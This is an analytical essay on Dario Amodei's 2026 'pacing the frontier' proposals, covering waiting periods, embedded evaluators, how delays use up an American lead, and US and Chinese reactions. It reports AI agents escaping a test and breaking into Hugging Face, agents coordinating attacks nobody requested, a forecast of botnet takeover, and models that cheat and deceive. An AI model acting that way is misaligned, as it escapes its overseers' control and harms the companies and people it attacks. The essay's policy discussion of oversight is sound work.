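Anthropic has long justified its work much as governments justify pairing growth with safety. Its reasoning is that if a careful company stayed out, humanity might lose the benefits of AI or authoritarian powers might get them first. So it built frontier models and put a substantial part of its effort into reducing the risks. In September 2026, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that this was no longer enough, and that capabilities must also advance more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The dispute that followed was about whether safety spending can succeed without controlling the pace of AI development.

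### From safety spending to pacing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that, over the previous months, AI companies had become more willing to discuss slowing down. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had learned to exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June, it called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause and said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company.

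A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories signed it, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

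The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if it ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI endorsed the proposal as a company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Mowshowitz argued that without early preparation, companies and governments might be unable to coordinate, or might have to use much worse methods.

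The letter was about pacing rather than a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that the driver can't switch off.

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, as Mok (2026) describes in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Amodei published his essay four days later. In January he had called a substantial slowdown untenable, and he gave two reasons for changing his mind:

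- Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.
- The agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

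If AI speeds up building new models but not understanding them, the same safety budget buys less safety for each model, and money alone may not be enough. But AI might speed up safety research just as much, and then spending could keep up without limits on capabilities. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, doubts that using AI for safety research will solve the problem soon. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he calls the companies' plans for it "nebulous".

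The break-in is weaker evidence for slowing down, because better-isolated computers might have prevented it without slowing development. The botnet forecast is one well-informed person's judgement, and people who expect slower progress or better defences will think the danger will come later.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models sometimes cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers use it well. The benefit also depends on later models resembling today's closely enough for the lessons to apply.

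### What a country can do without its rival

The September plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders roughly the same access as its employees. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They need government support, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
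3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, called this the first time a laboratory had taken such measures without waiting for others, but considered the measures modest.

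On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block its release, or even its training and internal use.
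3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. It could take the form of a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a significantly stronger model may help to improve later ones.
5. The law also moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Risk assessments, tests and evaluators are safety investments in the usual sense. A government could require all of them without slowing the industry much, unless it blocked a model because of a bad result. The waiting period, however, delays even a model that has passed every test.

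| Measure | Who can start it | What it needs from China |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | One company | Nothing |
| Risk assessments, tests and power to block a model | One country | Nothing, but delays use up the lead |
| Waiting periods and limits on the rate of progress | A country with frontier laboratories, ideally with its allies | Nothing at first; restraint if the delay would exceed the lead |
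| Chip export controls | The United States and allies that make chips or chipmaking equipment | Nothing, but they may make China less willing to cooperate |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Two governments | Participation |
| Worldwide limits on frontier development | All the main AI powers | Agreement and a way to verify it |

A country without frontier laboratories can test the models its people use and refuse to buy bad ones, but it cannot make a foreign laboratory wait before using a new model in research.

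Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He also wants to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, block its remote use of foreign data centres, and protect American models from theft and distillation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backs three export-control bills.

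Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He also warned against relying on companies to regulate themselves, because one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others are careful.

### How much safety a lead can buy

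Amodei's plan assumes that the leader in AI can use part of its lead to work on safety. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. He argues that Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down by more than that.

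A waiting period could quickly use up a country's lead. Suppose American laboratories build a stronger model every three months. Each model doubles the speed of their research, but the next is twice as hard to build, so without a waiting period the pace stays steady. A Chinese rival builds models at the same pace but started later.

Now the United States requires a wait of 90 days. For those three months, the laboratories have to use the previous model for research, so they work at half speed and get through only a month and a half of work. The next model therefore arrives a month and a half late. In general, the delay for each model is:

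delay = wait × (1 − 1 / g)

g is how many times faster research goes with the new model. The table uses 30-day months and assumes the rival's pace does not change.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from each wait of 60 to 90 days | Waits that use up a 3-month lead | Waits that use up a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 12–18 days | 5–7.5 | 20–30 |
| Twice as fast | 30–45 days | 2–3 | 8–12 |
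| 4 times as fast | 45–68 days | 1.3–2 | 5.3–8 |
| Research stops completely during the wait | 60–90 days | 1–1.5 | 4–6 |

If each model doubles research speed and the wait is 90 days, a new American model appears every four and a half months. A three-month lead lasts nine months, and a 12-month lead lasts three years. With a 60-day wait, the three-month lead lasts one year and the 12-month lead lasts four years.

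The same rule therefore uses up little of the lead when AI adds little to research, and more as AI's contribution grows. The rule has the greatest effect on recursive self-improvement when that process is strongest, which is also when it uses up the lead fastest.

Lifland's group used a more detailed model. It assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. The rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle estimates from a wide range. Subtracting them from the two leads gives:

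| Milestone | Left of a 3-month lead | Left of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | 1 month | 10 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Nothing; the former leader is 0.5 to 2 months behind | 7 to 8.5 months |

By most of the measures described earlier, the real American lead is closer to three months than to 12. With a lead that short, the United States could wait a little and stay ahead, but it couldn't wait the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

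The lead would last longer if an American slowdown also slowed China. If Chinese laboratories lost half a day for every day American ones lost, because they had less to copy, a three-month lead would allow six months of delay and a 12-month lead would allow two years. For a three-month lead to allow a year of delay, Chinese laboratories would have to lose three quarters of a day for each day American ones lost. Nobody has measured how much an American slowdown would slow Chinese laboratories.

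Export controls could also let American laboratories slow down without China catching up. If the controls cut the speed of Chinese development by a third, American laboratories could slow down by a third for as long as the controls worked. This is the best argument for combining pacing with export controls. But Chan expects the controls to strengthen China's own chip industry, so their effect might fade just as the United States came to rely on it.

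Using up the whole lead would also be risky. Public tests do not show what either side has kept secret, so a government that believed it had a six-month lead might have only three months. The rule would have to apply to every American laboratory, because a delay at one company mainly helps its American competitors, as OpenAI's pauses did.

A longer delay does not necessarily slow AI development more. In Lifland's model, a 14-day wait for every new AI model postponed the two milestones by about two and four weeks. Postponing one training run by six weeks delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the laboratory continued its other research. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's short waiting period may therefore matter more than its postponed training run, if the company keeps to it.

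A waiting period gives safety work a head start. The proposed rule covers only research that makes later models more capable, so during the wait a laboratory could still test its new model and use it for safety research. Someone inside the company would have to check what the model was working on, which is one reason the speed limit depends on embedded evaluators. The evaluators would sometimes face difficult decisions because safety and capabilities research overlap.

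### Objections in the United States

House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the country could lose its edge under a moratorium. Amodei does not propose one, but the example shows that even a waiting period could eliminate a three-month lead. Johnson's faith in self-regulation is harder to defend, because companies face pressure to shorten their tests when competitors carry on.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a middle position. Qi reported him as saying that laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that the United States must stay ahead. Amodei and Bessent agree that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so they may disagree mainly about how much of the US lead to give up by slowing down.

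*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) questions what Amodei and Bessent mean by a lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers. Amodei warns that China could dominate democracies with AI-driven drones, but building them takes minerals, energy and supply chains as well as a good model. If a few months at the frontier matter less than Amodei and Bessent think, the United States can risk a longer slowdown. Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could frighten Beijing into acting against Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

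David Sacks called the proposed slowdown "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to protect itself. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) develops this objection. Established companies can afford expensive tests and audits, while newcomers may struggle. Amodei's September essay also appeared a day after reports that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion in a public share sale. The company had signed computing contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, which suggests it was not preparing to slow down.

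Some of the proposals count against this explanation. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly stop states from going further, and any weakening of AI companies' legal liability for harm. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for both. But the plan could still benefit Anthropic, because if all laboratories wait equally long, the one in front is likely to stay there. A government can make regulatory capture less likely by choosing the evaluators itself and applying the rules only to frontier models, so that small developers do not have to pay for the same tests.

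Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts the company winning the race but draws a different conclusion. He thinks competition for customers and investors makes the worst outcomes more likely and that regulation can change those incentives. So he objects to letting the industry set its own pace, a position compatible with Amodei's later call for binding laws.

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft supported the September proposal, and that two days earlier Nvidia's Jensen Huang had disagreed with the idea of slowing down. Huang has an obvious financial interest because his company sells AI chips.

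Whether Congress will act is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects Trump to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats.

### The Chinese response

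China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants China to cooperate on pacing but also wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models.

Other analysts told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the disagreement between American companies and officials was superficial because both wanted to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies were trying to turn a temporary technical lead into permanent rules.

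These comments follow the government's position closely, so they are better evidence of how Beijing presents the dispute than of what Chinese experts privately think. Ma's prediction also looks too strong after Anthropic postponed a training run and OpenAI stopped some of its training.

Xiang's objection is more serious. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would stay ahead, so China would need something in return for agreeing, such as the shared technology in Stafford and Trager's model. Export controls rule out the most obvious things the United States could offer. They might still help in negotiations if the United States relaxed them in exchange for verified restraint, but that would mean giving up the measure Amodei relies on to protect the American lead.

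Shultz thinks Amodei's language also makes cooperation harder. He criticises Amodei for implying, without evidence, that Chinese developers do not care about losing control of AI. If they do care, an agreement may be easier to reach than Amodei assumes.

### Critics who want a longer slowdown

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks the whole plan is too weak. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and the American lead is nowhere near that long. He therefore proposes the following sequence:

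1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious.
2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If China seems determined to race whatever happens, the United States resumes development, but as slowly as it can without losing.

The pause would test how China responds to American restraint, but three months of it could erase the entire American lead if China kept its pace. The United States would therefore have to negotiate within those months or accept the risk of falling behind.

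*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty. Its supporters concede that it would end the United States' technological lead, might expose sensitive information to inspectors, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They still prefer it because they consider a race more dangerous.

Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind Amodei's plan. Amodei hopes to create a "race to the top", in which Anthropic succeeds commercially and other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's safety practices are far from good enough, especially since a company can influence its competitors from second place. A government that subsidises a careful national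 champion has the same problem, because competitors may copy the champion's precautions but will also try to match its speed.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Both governments issued written results on AI from the September meeting. The later claims about military AI came from officials' statements.

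| Meeting | Written results | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November; a channel for communicating about AI incidents | Xi said that AI must develop under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | No published text on military AI | Trump announced "minimum guardrails"; Bessent said that humans would always take part in military decisions that use AI |

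Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and the White House fact sheet both include the dialogue and the incident channel. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as producing few breakthroughs and contrasts Xi's comment with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity.

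The November results are vaguer. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but did not define it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The claim that they agreed to involve humans in military AI decisions comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). This matters because a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is technically involved in the decision.

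The incident channel could still be useful in a crisis like the one in RAND's runaway AI exercise, where players needed to know whether China was behind an attack. A quick denial from Beijing would help only if Washington could check it, so the two governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence to share, such as records of an AI agent's actions. They could begin with incidents that embarrass neither military, such as an agent that escapes from a company's test and attacks computers abroad.

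The channel and the dialogue do not limit how quickly either country may train stronger models. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Unless later talks produce restraint that both sides can verify, any American slowdown will have to fit within the American lead or whatever extra time export controls and China's reliance on American research provide.
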